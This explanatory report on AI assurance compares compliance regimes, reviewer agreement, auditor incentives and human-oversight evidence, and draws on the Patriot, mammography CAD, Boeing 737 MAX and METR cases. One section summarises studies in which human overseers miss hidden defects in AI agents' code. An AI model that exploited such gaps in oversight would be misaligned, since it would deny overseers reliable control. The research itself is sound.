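These officials must verify that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also review the plans for realistic testing and, before the weapon is fielded, the test results and the training. Lawyers separately examine whether the weapon is legal under the law of war, for example whether it can be aimed at a military target. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the other requirements but not the legal review. Some weapons don't need senior approval, including certain supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack.

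"Appropriate" is as open to interpretation here as in the AI Act, but named officials have to decide what it means for each weapon. That makes responsibility clear inside the department. Outsiders rarely see the reasoning, so they can seldom judge whether the officials chose the right standard.

| Scheme | What reviewers examine | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | One system and its file | The provider or a notified body | Declaration of conformity and CE mark |
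| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's procedures | A certification body | Certificate for the organisation |
| NIST framework | An organisation's own practice | The organisation | No formal verdict |
| Directive 3000.09 | One weapon | Senior officials, after legal review | Approval to develop, then to field |

### Would two reviewers reach the same verdict?

A verdict is weak evidence about a system if it depends on which reviewer reads the file. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) measured how far people with legal training agree about the AI Act. Companies keep their technical files confidential, so the researchers had a language model write 120 extracts from imaginary ones. The extracts described eight kinds of system, such as credit scoring and emergency dispatch, and each concerned one of five articles of the Act (9, 10, 12, 14 and 15). The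 researchers told the model to make a third of the systems comply and to build violations into the rest.

Six people then attended a training session on the Act. All were law students, law graduates or qualified lawyers with an interest in regulation. Three of them read each extract and scored the probability that the system complied, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They also rated how realistic the extracts were, giving a median of 4 out of 5.

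The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement they observed with the disagreement they would expect by chance:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The experts' alpha was 0.651, so they disagreed about 35 per cent as much as they would have by chance. Marino and colleagues call this moderate agreement, too low for strong conclusions. The experts disagreed most about a risk-management extract for a credit-scoring system, which one expert scored 1 and the other two scored 5.

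Much of the disagreement came from two people. One tended to score about 0.9 points below the group and the other about 0.6 points above it. Without them, alpha rises to 0.786. Marino and colleagues kept both people's scores in the main analysis, which seems right, because companies will also meet strict and lenient reviewers.

Real assessments could be more consistent than this, because a reviewer can normally read the whole file, question the engineers and ask for more tests, and future standards should leave less room for interpretation. They could also be less consistent, because a company with good lawyers will probably produce more borderline files than a language model prompted to include a violation. Nearly a third of the 360 scores were 5s, which suggests that many of the extracts were clear cases, where agreement is higher.

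The researchers also gave the extracts to ten AI models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median score on 113 of the 120. OpenAI's o3 mini was more lenient than the median on 54 per cent of them. These models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. The comparison makes the models look somewhat better than they are, because the median of three scores is steadier than any one expert's judgement. It also measures only whether a model agrees with lawyers about a document. Neither the lawyers nor the models could check whether a document was true, because the systems it described did not exist.

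### Who wants the system to pass?

The employees who write the documents often benefit if the system passes. McCormack and colleagues interviewed fifteen people, who described compliance teams cut off from daily operations and companies that tended to do only the minimum the law required. Bonuses often depended on company objectives such as obtaining a certificate, so employees had a financial reason to assess their systems favourably. The interviews suggest that some could get away with lying. Reviews tended to check whether documents existed more than whether they were any good.

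Outside auditors had incentives too, since the companies they audited paid them. In some audits for certificates such as ISO 27001, the standard for information security, the auditor discussed the findings with the company before writing the official report. This could be innocent, since auditors should correct any misunderstandings before publishing. But an unrecorded conversation also gives the company a chance to talk the auditor out of a finding.

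Only two of the fifteen interviewees mentioned financial pressure on auditors to approve, though the other thirteen did not necessarily deny it. Both worked in IT infrastructure or cybersecurity at companies with more than 40,000 staff. The researchers recruited interviewees through their own professional networks, and even in a random sample, two out of fifteen would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 2 to 40 per cent. None of the interviewees was an auditor or a lawyer, so the study has no account of this pressure from auditors themselves.

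A sample of fifteen interviewees can show that a problem exists and how it works, but not how common it is. The mechanism is plausible, and it matters for the AI Act because so many providers will assess themselves. The same interviews give somewhat firmer support to broader complaints. Eleven of the fifteen said that compliance relied too much on good faith and assumptions, and eleven said that standards specific to AI were lacking.

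### Records that engineers cannot backdate

One way to make compliance records more reliable is to have software write them. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues complain that most teams write their compliance reports by hand, separately from the code that trains the model, so an auditor may receive evidence that is six months out of date. Their tool produces the records while the model trains. It uses OSCAL, a format NIST developed for cybersecurity that lets a computer read both the rule and the result. They added 16 fields for AI, including the threshold, the reason for choosing it, the risk it addresses and what should happen if the system fails.

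A compliance officer writes the checks before training starts. The software then runs them and stores the results, along with digital fingerprints of the data and the model, which would reveal any later change to either. If a check fails, the software can stop the training and log the fault for repair.

The researchers tried this on a credit-scoring model built from 1,000 records of German borrowers. The model passed four of five checks. It failed the fifth, which compared outcomes for different age groups, because the ratio was 0.286 and the minimum was 0.50. The team then adjusted the model to treat men and women more equally, but the age problem remained. The record showed it as unresolved, whereas a company writing its own summary might have been tempted to leave it out.

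The test also shows that people still have to choose the limits that an automated check applies. For sex, the policy required a ratio of at least 0.80, citing the "four-fifths rule", a 1978 guideline from the US agency that handles workplace discrimination. The team thus used an American hiring rule to fill a gap in a European law on lending. For age, it set a laxer limit of 0.50 and did not explain why in the paper.

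The result for sex is also unclear. The paper's table gives a ratio of 0.818, which passes, but its breakdown gives rates of 35.16 per cent for women and 27.68 per cent for men, a ratio of 0.787, which fails. Counting people with the opposite outcome would give 0.90, which passes easily. A machine-readable record makes such discrepancies easier to find, but somebody still has to notice them and choose the right ratio.

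In the second trial, the tool recorded 37 results for a program that outlines organs on CT scans. Both trials showed that the tool can produce valid records for quite different systems. No auditor used the records to reach a verdict, so nobody knows whether they would lead to better verdicts. Cilla Ugarte also founded the company that makes the tool.

### Bringing in an outsider

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a procedure for independent assessors to reduce conflicts of interest. The assessor interviews everyone from the organisation's leaders to the people the system affects, and collects data, code and test results. The assessor then uses a scoring guide to rate each stage of the work on four levels, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". Process and results get separate scores, so a high score for process cannot hide a poor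 result.

The researchers tried the procedure on two systems and interviewed eleven people. One system labelled business documents at a large private firm. According to the interviews, the firm had already abandoned it because leaders had wanted to be seen doing something with AI, there was little evidence that the idea would work, and the team had not properly consulted the intended users. One designer described it as "building something that no one was asking for". The other system helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. A staff member who used it wanted to know how it affected people in need of housing, but had no way to find out.

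A normal compliance file might well have missed these problems, because a system can have complete records even if nobody wants it. But the researchers fully tested only the interview part of the procedure. They collected no performance figures, data or documentation for either system, and they interviewed nobody who had applied for housing. An assessor with only this evidence would probably have to give the lowest of the procedure's four final grades, which is for cases where the assessor has had inadequate access.

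Six experts in auditing and governance also judged the procedure after a ten-minute presentation. Most thought it clear and thorough, but some expected assessors to disagree, the problem Marino and colleagues measured. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment. Companies that expect a bad grade have the least reason to volunteer, so a voluntary scheme would mostly examine the careful ones. PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, partly funded the study.

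### What a test score cannot do for an injured patient

All this is valuable to anyone harmed by a system because it helps them find out who is to blame, though soldiers and engineers may agree with Plummer that it mainly ensures that somebody can take the blame.

Suppose the fracture software finds 95 per cent of fractures, as its maker promised, but misses one in a child's wrist. The bone heals badly and the child loses some movement in the hand. The test score doesn't help the parents, because a tool that finds 95 per cent of fractures will miss one in twenty, but the documents could help them a lot. The data records may show that the maker trained the software almost entirely on adults. The risk file may show that the maker knew this was dangerous, and the instructions may show whether it warned the hospital. The logs may show whether the software raised an alert that the doctor dismissed.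 The declaration of conformity names the company responsible.

Records kept under the AI Act can support a compensation claim under other laws, though the Act itself does not award compensation. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. Under the directive, a court can order a manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise. The same presumption applies if the injured person shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered. A company that fails to meet Articles 9 to 15 could therefore lose a lawsuit as well as pay a fine.

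This also gives companies a reason to be careful before anyone is hurt. An engineer who has to sign a statement that the risk to children is acceptable may decide to test the software on children first. It partly addresses the concern of the radiologist who told Cano Abadía and Goisauf that nobody would answer for the software's failures.

The same file can also protect the maker. A maker that warned hospitals not to use the software on children can shift much of the blame to a hospital that used it on them anyway. That may be fair, but it gives makers a reason to fill their instructions with warnings that few people will read.

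The records also have to last long enough. The provider must keep the technical file for ten years. It must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, normally at least six months, but the Act does not specify how much longer any particular system needs. A patient might learn two years after a scan that the software had missed a tumour. If the provider had chosen to keep the logs for only one year, it could still show how it had designed and tested the software, but there might be no record of what the doctor saw on the screen.

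## Does a human in charge make a system more trustworthy?

Human oversight means that a person can monitor, override or stop a system. Evaluators, users and compliance reviewers all want it, but they check for it in different ways. When a hospital uses software to detect fractures, the reviewer checks that a competent doctor has the authority to overrule it. The evaluator measures whether the doctor and the software together make fewer mistakes than either would alone. The doctor, who is the user, wants to know whether they have enough time and on-screen information to judge each X-ray. An arrangement can easily pass the reviewer's check and fail the other two.

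### What the rules ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware that they may rely on the system too much (automation bias). For systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

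The detailed list covers what overseers are able to do, not how well they do it, although an evaluator could read "effectively" as a demand for results. A company could satisfy every item on the list without knowing whether any doctor had ever caught an error.

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), also leaves the standard open. It links "appropriate levels of human judgment" to training and realistic testing, which must give "sufficient confidence" in the weapon, but sets no level that a tester could measure. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping this ambiguous wording from the 2012 version.

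### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It put the 370 comparisons from these experiments on a common scale, Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores.

People working with AI did better than people working alone, by a *g* of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI beat about 74 per cent of people working alone. But people and AI together did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by a *g* of 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On the measures these experiments used, an organisation would on average have done better to use only the stronger of the two.

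The result depended heavily on which was stronger. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. One group of researchers ran the same experiment with three tasks, including these two:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
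| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI has got it wrong. People identifying birds could do this, but people judging hotel reviews were barely better than chance on their own. This is awkward for rules that require human oversight, because organisations often buy AI for tasks it does better than their staff.

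The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53. Only 171 comparisons also included the AI alone, and in these the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. The agents may have made mistakes, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies and found the same pattern.

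Both are averages over very different tasks, so they don't show that every combination of people and AI does badly. In the newer analysis, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though it did not establish that dividing the work caused the better results. Most oversight rules instead call for a person to check a decision the machine has already made.

### Can overseers catch errors?

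According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, catching an error depends on whether it is detectable, the overseer can recognise it and the available interventions work. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, often make errors that are hard to detect. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents that wrote code. The overseers ran tests and inspected the output, but never obtained the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found many more of the defects on some tasks than on others.

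*Looks Fine to Me* distinguishes perceived oversight (how well people think they are checking), behavioural oversight (what they do) and effective oversight (whether the checking works). An audit log of every click and test shows only behavioural oversight.

A better display may not make people much more accurate at checking an agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies and found that people missed small but important errors. The researchers then designed a display that spelled out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

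Experts also abandon correct answers after seeing an AI's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI advice, judging whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25 per cent. They changed their judgement to match the AI's 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and replacing a right answer with a wrong one in 38. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The paper gives the rate of automation bias as 7 per cent, or 38 out of 560. This probably understates how susceptible the experts were to bad advice, because the 560 include cases where the AI was right.

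Other evidence is more favourable to experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) points out that many experiments showing automation bias used crowd workers with no stake in the task. Three studies of experts doing tasks like those in their own work found much weaker evidence of it, and four others found none. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found automation bias rates of at most 9 per cent in both groups. That experiment counted only people who followed wrong advice, not people who overlooked something because the AI did not mention it.

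The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-suggested labels. Participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI.

Article 14 relies partly on telling overseers about a system's limits. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested a similar approach in 2023 with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or loan. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others had a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the generic-AI group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, but this group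 followed its AI's advice just as often as the fair-AI group did.

The participants did not follow the AI blindly. An abstract of the same study by Gaudeul and colleagues gives the rate of agreement as 55 per cent, and a coin toss would have agreed with the AI about half the time. Participants also had a reason to follow the discriminatory AI, because they earned more by choosing applicants who performed well and this generic model was more accurate. In later interviews, they said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

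Most of this evidence comes from artificial checking tasks, a limitation noted in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in their ordinary work. The best-documented case in which overseers had real authority and lives depended on them is more than 20 years old.

### The Patriot crews of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them by computer and can fire automatically. Its manufacturer, Raytheon, described it as having "man-in-the-loop (human) override", according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

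On 22 March 2003, a Patriot system in Kuwait displayed a British Tornado descending towards its base as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the Patriot crew. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because its transponder had lost power. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted query. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace.

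The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and "trust the Patriot system", and had not focused on recognising false alarms. They fired and killed both airmen. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

Commanders then tried to give people a chance to check before a battery fired. They put the launchers on standby, so that a battery could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made its launchers ready. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s, describes how this safeguard failed. When radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. The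 officer did not know, or did not remember, that the batteries were in automatic mode, and one of them fired at once. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

The Army asked Hawley's laboratory to explain the two incidents. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) reported that US Patriot units had fired on 11 targets during the invasion, two of them friendly aircraft. Earlier tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified what it detected, but the crews' training had not taken this into account. Crews had practised "rote drills" instead of judgment, and the Army often gave key posts to inexperienced people. Hawley placed much of the responsibility on decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before.

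In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley argued that an automated system operated by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Patriot-type systems already had to operate under "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term, and officials considered the requirement met even if it meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have satisfied many compliance reviewers, because they had completed their training, had the authority to hold fire and obeyed the rules of engagement. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that US Central Command found no negligence. But the crew lacked the extra time and the view of the surrounding airspace that a user would have asked for. An evaluator could have exposed the problem beforehand by testing the crew and computer together on a friendly aircraft with a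 failed transponder.

The Army later added checks to the chain of command and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But it barely lengthened the training, and in 2017 Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests when events did not go as planned. Hawley wanted to keep automation, since a large missile attack could overwhelm people who tried to approve every shot. But the computer handles ambiguous situations badly, and people can help with those only if they have the time and expertise.

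### Can an oversight rule do harm?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and found two flaws: people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and because everyone assumes they can, governments feel free to adopt algorithms they would otherwise have to improve or reject.

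Green's clearest example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The court worried about errors and bias, but allowed judges to consult the program when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the tool has no purpose if it may not change any decision, and that if it does change decisions, it needs to be accurate and fair in the first place.

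Human oversight can also shift blame from the people who chose a system to the employee who acts on its output. Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false match by a facial-recognition system. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

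The evidence that people oversee algorithms badly is strong, though the studies of experts suggest that Green's account is too pessimistic for some professions. The claim that human oversight lends legitimacy to doubtful systems is harder to establish. Green shows that officials cite human oversight to defend such systems, but not how many they would have dropped without it. The link between oversight and use is fairly direct in the Wisconsin case, because the court made judicial discretion a condition of using the program.

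Defenders of oversight reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. *Better Together*, an article on the AI Act, connects it with accountability, empathy and preventing discrimination. When a named doctor makes the final decision, a patient knows whom to ask for an explanation. This works only if the doctor could realistically have decided otherwise. After the F/A-18 incident, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had not stopped the engagement. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

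The need for appeals is a better argument for human involvement, because it does not require people to be more accurate than the machine on average. Suppose an algorithm refuses a woman housing assistance because her recorded income is too high, but she lost her job last week. She needs somebody who can listen to her and change the decision. Green accepts that decisions should respond to individual circumstances and that automation threatens people's ability to challenge them. But he warns that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review, and that a review comes only after the harm. Hearing appeals is a different job from approving every output, so an official might do it well and still be a poor routine checker.

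Averages can also hide rare cases. A doctor who adds several trivial errors but prevents one death would lower a team's average accuracy and still be well worth having. We can't tell from meta-analyses like Vaccaro and colleagues' whether overseers do this. But people are also most likely to miss rare errors. The general who commissioned the Patriot investigation described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

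Green proposes that agencies be required to show through experiments that their form of human oversight works, and to win public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. This is not a proposal to let algorithms run without people. Those who defend oversight because it prevents rare disasters need the same experiments to support their claim.

### How to test the overseers

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible checks, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. In one such experiment, a seeded-error test, testers plant known errors among a system's outputs and count how many the overseers catch.

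In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether 20 primary-care doctors would catch errors in AI-written replies to patients, as PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes. Each doctor received 18 patient messages with draft replies, four of which contained errors. According to a summary by Epocrates, the doctors sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts without any edits, and 13 to 15 of the 20 did not deal adequately with the errors. Yet 75 per cent of them considered the drafts safe, so a survey of their opinions would have been reassuring despite the errors they missed.

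A hospital could test oversight of its fracture software in a similar way. Over three months, it might slip 600 old X-rays with confirmed diagnoses into the doctors' normal work, with the software's answer wrong on 60 and right on 540. Using old X-rays means that a missed error harms nobody. The hospital would record three things:

- **Share caught.** Suppose the doctors correct 45 of the 60 errors, or 75 per cent.
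- **Wrongful overrides.** Suppose they reject 27 of the 540 correct answers, or 5 per cent.
- **Time taken.** The doctors must catch the errors at their usual pace, because a result from a quiet room with no queue would say little about a busy night shift.

Wrongful overrides matter more than they may seem to. When software is usually right, the doctors have far more chances to spoil a correct answer than to fix a wrong one. If their two rates stayed the same, 10,000 X-rays would turn out like this:

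| Software's error rate | Errors without doctors | Errors they fix | Errors they add | Errors with doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 750 | 450 | 700 |
| 5% | 500 | 375 | 475 | 600 |
| 1% | 100 | 75 | 495 | 520 |

In general, if the software is wrong on a share *e* of cases, and overseers catch a share *c* of its errors and wrongly override a share *w* of its correct answers, they reduce the number of errors only when

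*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*)

These doctors break even when the AI's error rate is 6.25 per cent. This may partly explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found that people improved on weaker AI and made stronger AI worse. But the errors may not be equally serious. At an AI error rate of 1 per cent, the doctors would still do more good than harm if missing a fracture were at least seven times as bad as an unnecessary plaster cast. Somebody has to decide how much worse a missed fracture is, because test results can't measure that.

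The hospital could then write an acceptance criterion, such as "doctors working at normal speed shall catch at least 70 per cent of seeded errors and wrongly override no more than 2 per cent of correct answers". The doctors in this example would fail on overrides. They caught 45 of the 60 seeded errors, or 75 per cent, but would not clearly pass on that measure either, because their true rate could plausibly be from about 63 to 84 per cent. If the true rate is 75 per cent, the hospital would need roughly 300 seeded errors to show that it exceeds 70.

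Testers also have to plant the right errors. Obvious errors make the overseers look good, and testers can't plant errors that nobody has imagined. Doctors will be more alert than usual if the planted errors are too frequent or if they learn to recognise the old X-rays. Weapons crews would need a simulator. Hawley reports that after the Patriot incidents, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended training with confusing scenarios that contain "unbriefed surprises". These scenarios could also test crews if the Army recorded how often they held their fire on friendly aircraft and how often they let real missiles through.

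If the doctors overseeing the software fail, the hospital has other remedies besides more training. It could give them more time for each X-ray, tell them which kinds of fracture the software tends to miss, or let them override it only for those fractures. If none of this works, the hospital should stop listing the doctors as a safeguard against the software's errors and approve the software only if it is safe enough without them.

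## Why can one system pass one group's test and fail another's?

Evaluators, users and compliance reviewers can measure the same system correctly and still disagree about whether it works. Suppose a hospital buys a tool that reads scans and raises an alert when it detects signs of a disease. The tool raises an alert for 92 per cent of patients who have the disease (its sensitivity) and raises no alert for 90 per cent of those who don't (its specificity).

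The evaluator tests the tool on 1,000 old scans, half of them from patients with the disease. Nine alerts in ten are right, so the tool passes. The hospital then uses it to screen 10,000 people, of whom only 2 per cent have the disease:

| | Test set | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 500 | 200 |
| Patients without it | 500 | 9,800 |
| Correct alerts | 460 | 184 |
| False alerts | 50 | 980 |
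| Share of alerts that are right | 90% | 16% |

The tool's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both columns. The share of correct alerts falls because there are now 49 healthy patients for every sick one, and each healthy patient is a chance for a false alert. In general:

odds that an alert is right = (sick patients / healthy patients) × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

For this tool, the last part is 0.92 / 0.10, or 9.2. In the test set, the odds were 1 to 1 before the alert and 9.2 to 1 after it. In the screening programme, they start at 1 to 49 and rise only to 9.2 to 49, so about 16 per cent of alerts are right. For half its alerts to be right at this rate of disease, the tool would need a specificity of about 98.1 per cent.

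The radiologists soon notice that five in six alerts are false. Suppose they start acting on only 40 per cent of alerts and pick out the correct ones no better than chance. They then follow up about 74 of the 184 correct alerts, so the hospital catches 37 per cent of its 200 sick patients through the tool. The radiologists may find others without it.

The compliance reviewer finds in the log that a named doctor signed off each of the 1,164 alerts, with a time and a reason. The evaluator can truthfully report that the tool detects 92 per cent of cases, and the reviewer that doctors reviewed 100 per cent of its alerts. The hospital could not learn from either figure that 126 of its 200 sick patients got no benefit from the tool.

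### When the test cases are unlike the real ones

Computer-aided detection (CAD), the older imaging software that Tate cites, had a similar history. It marks suspicious areas on mammograms for radiologists to check. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases with and without the software. Thirty-one of the cases were mammograms that earlier screening had judged negative, from women who turned out to have cancer. The radiologists identified cancer in 42.1 per cent of their readings of these cases with CAD, compared with 32.2 per cent without it. They also recalled 23.9 per cent of the women without cancer for further tests when using CAD, up from 16.9 per cent.

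The trade-off would probably be much worse in ordinary American screening than in the experiment, where radiologists made about two extra false recalls for every extra cancer they found. About a quarter of the women in the experiment had cancer, compared with about 5 in 1,000 in ordinary screening. If radiologists detected cancers and recalled healthy women at the same rates there, they would recall about 140 more healthy women for each extra cancer they found.

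*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms that American radiologists read with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 129,807 they read without it. The radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Sensitivity was 85.3 per cent with CAD and 87.3 per cent without, and specificity was also nearly the same.

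The radiologists recalled no more women with CAD (8.7 per cent) than without it (9.1 per cent), so they must have dismissed nearly all its marks. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even if CAD improved sensitivity by a fifth, the most optimistic estimate, radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer detected.

CAD may even have done harm. Among 107 radiologists who used it only some of the time, sensitivity was 83.3 per cent with it and 89.6 per cent without. An earlier study had found that radiologists were more likely to overlook a visible abnormality if the software had not marked it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about the sensitivity result because it comes from a subgroup. Their study was also observational, so radiologists may have used CAD more often on difficult mammograms, though the researchers adjusted for several differences between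 patients.

The rarity of cancer in practice probably explains CAD's failure at least as well as the effect of being in an experiment, which is Tate's explanation. A radiologist has good reason to take each mark seriously when one case in four is cancer, but not when only one in two hundred is.

Meanwhile, CAD had passed other groups' tests. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payments for CAD in 2002. By 2008 radiologists were using it on 74 per cent of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. CAD cost more than $400 million a year, but anybody who judged it by regulatory approval or adoption would have called it a success.

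A newer AI system has done better in a trial that avoided this problem. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women in Sweden's ordinary screening programme, where cancer was as rare as it is in practice. Half were randomly assigned to the usual system, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. For the other half, AI decided whether a mammogram needed one reader or two, and helped the readers detect cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without, and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. Earlier results from the same trial, summarised in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), showed that readers using AI detected 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent less reading work.

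The main test was how many cancers came to light after a screening had missed them, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided in advance that the AI would pass if they could rule out a rate more than 20 per cent higher than without AI. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so the AI passed, but the trial did not show that it reduced these cancers.

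The trial compared two ways of organising a screening programme, so it can't separate the benefit of better software from the benefit of choosing which mammograms get a second reader. This may not matter to the hospital that runs the programme, because it would adopt both together.

### When the test leaves out the crew

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both crashes involved MCAS, conventional flight-control software that pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions.

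Many pilots did not know that the MCAS software existed, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing had redesigned it in 2016 so that it also worked at low speeds. AirInsight reports that hours after the redesign won approval, Boeing asked to remove references to MCAS from the crew manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing also tried to persuade regulators not to require expensive simulator training, according to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*.

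US guidelines assume that a pilot will respond within four seconds if MCAS activates when it shouldn't. When Boeing tested this in a simulator, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds, according to Business Jet Traveler. Boeing did not give this result to the FAA or the airlines, and no rule required it to.

The FAA had approved an aircraft on the assumption that its pilots would react in four seconds, but passengers were flying with pilots who might never have heard of the software. A trust questionnaire would not have revealed this, because pilots could not rate software they didn't know about.

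The 737 MAX won regulatory approval and then failed its users, but it had compliance problems too. Investigators for the Democratic majority on a US House committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from both the FAA and pilots. An alert that warns when two sensors disagree did not work on about 80 per cent of the fleet, although it was a standard feature of the certified design. A better-informed regulator might have refused approval under the existing rules.

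Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had followed the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) argues that the regulations need repair if a "compliant" aircraft model can crash twice in five months. The simulator test supports this argument, because it was the best available evidence of how pilots would react and no rule required Boeing to disclose it.

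### When a faster step makes a slower job

In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial that compared what users believed about their tools with how long their work took. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 experienced software developers, who listed 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

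The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, and after the trial they estimated that it had saved them 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about the effect of AI.

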